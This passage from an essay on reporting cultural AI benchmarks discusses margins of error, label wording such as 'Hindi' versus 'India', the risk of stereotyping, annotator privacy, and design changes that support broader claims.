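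The test has 1,000 requests. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and the requests are independent, the margin of error on the 3.4-point gap is about 2.7 points. If the five requests about each custom or law always succeed or fail together, the margin grows to about six points. The lead could therefore be anywhere from fairly convincing to inconclusive, and the published averages aren't enough to tell. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored five points higher than Gemini in France, but with only 100 requests, that gap could easily be chance too.

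### When others quote the score

Careful wording may seem pointless if everyone who quotes a score drops the caveats. LLM Stats, a website that ranks models, gives each model a single score on its *Global PIQA* page. It describes the benchmark as covering "100 languages and cultures", and that description omits the warning about snapshots.

But the website took this phrase almost word for word from the paper's title, and it lost the caveat because that was somewhere else. People copy titles, column headings and score names, so exact wording is most likely to survive there. "Hindi score" is about as short as "India score" and far less misleading, though some people will still change it to "India".

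Results tables can stay readable because they don't need all seven items in every cell. Details that apply to every row, such as the year and question format, can go in the caption, and a row can be as short as "Hindi, India, 100 questions: 97% (92–99)". *Global PIQA* already combines language, script and region in one label, *por_latn_braz*, for Brazilian Portuguese. Bender and Friedman's short and long versions divide the information in a similar way.

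More exact labels can also prevent bad comparisons. If two tables both have a column called "India", readers will naturally compare the columns, even if one reports answers to two-option questions in Hindi and the other reports unprompted warnings.

### When finer labels create stereotypes

The most serious objection is that replacing "Indian" with "East Indian" or "Bengali Hindu" may only produce narrower stereotypes. Several of these teams share the concern. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues acknowledge that tests based on geography can reproduce regional stereotypes, which they tried to avoid by using verifiable facts from public sources. Zeng and colleagues warn that readers could mistake their groups for fixed identities, or for instructions on how to treat an individual user. Ayad and colleagues worry that developers might use their results to make superficial changes to a model's replies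 for particular groups.

Bagheri Nezhad calls the underlying problem reification, meaning treating a convenient category as if it were the culture itself, and recommends using such categories only as partial descriptions. One way is to report what particular people said instead of what a group is like. For example, a benchmark could replace the stereotype "East Indians wait for Durga Puja to go shopping" with the finding "At least four of five participants from East India named Durga Puja as the time when shops offer the most discounts," which also shows readers how few people the claim rests on.

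Even with this wording, a developer could train a model to assume that every user in Kolkata celebrates Durga Puja. Authors can discourage this by saying that the benchmark is for finding gaps in a model's knowledge and that a group label should not be used to guess what an individual believes or does. They can also report how many annotators disagreed with each answer, which makes it harder to present the answer as a rule for the whole group.

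Detailed descriptions also carry a privacy risk for small panels. Ten of the 20 annotators in XL-SafetyBench are co-authors, so their names are public. With two annotators per country, publishing each person's religion, age and home town could reveal more than they agreed to share. A team could ask annotators which details it may publish, or report them combined across several countries. If even that would identify someone, a description such as "two graduates who have lived in India for at least 15 years" is specific enough to warn readers about the limits of the answer key.

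### Design changes that support stronger claims

Sometimes it is better to change the test so that it supports a broader claim. Several useful changes take much less work than building a new benchmark.

| Change | Stronger claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Ask about the same customs directly as well as indirectly | The model knows a custom but does not mention it unprompted |
| Ask the same questions in English | Changing the language raises or lowers the score by a stated amount |
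| Add a second country that uses the same language | A gap between two countries is not due to the use of different languages |
| Report laws separately from customs | The model handles a country's laws well or badly |
| Have people from another region check the answer key | People in both regions share these customs |
| Write 100 questions with a group left out so far | The model does well or badly for that group too |

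Direct questions and English versions are among the cheapest additions. XL-SafetyBench has only 20 direct questions per country, and English versions reuse existing requests.

Choi and colleagues plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. This would remove most of the effect of language, but a model may still handle the Spanish of Madrid better than that of Buenos Aires. The countries' questions could also differ in difficulty. A team could reduce this difference by asking the same questions in all three countries where customs allow, with a separate answer key for each.

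A national label suits customs less well than laws, and the two can be separated without new data. But each country has only 25 scenarios about laws, which gives a margin of error of up to 20 points even if the scenarios are independent, and Choi and colleagues warn that results for single categories are imprecise. Claims about a model's knowledge of one country's laws would require scenarios about more laws, since additional scenarios about the same five laws would add less information.

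A benchmark team can support a broader claim by having people in another region check its answer key. Suppose two annotators in Delhi approve 20 customs and a panel in Patna recognises 15 of them. The team can then describe those 15 as shared by both panels and the other five as local to Delhi. It still couldn't justify calling the 15 "Indian", since nobody in Chennai or Guwahati has seen them, but each further panel would either extend the claim to another region or show that it doesn't hold there.

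The easiest change is to ask annotators for their home region, first language and other relevant background when they sign up, because some may not answer messages after the project ends.
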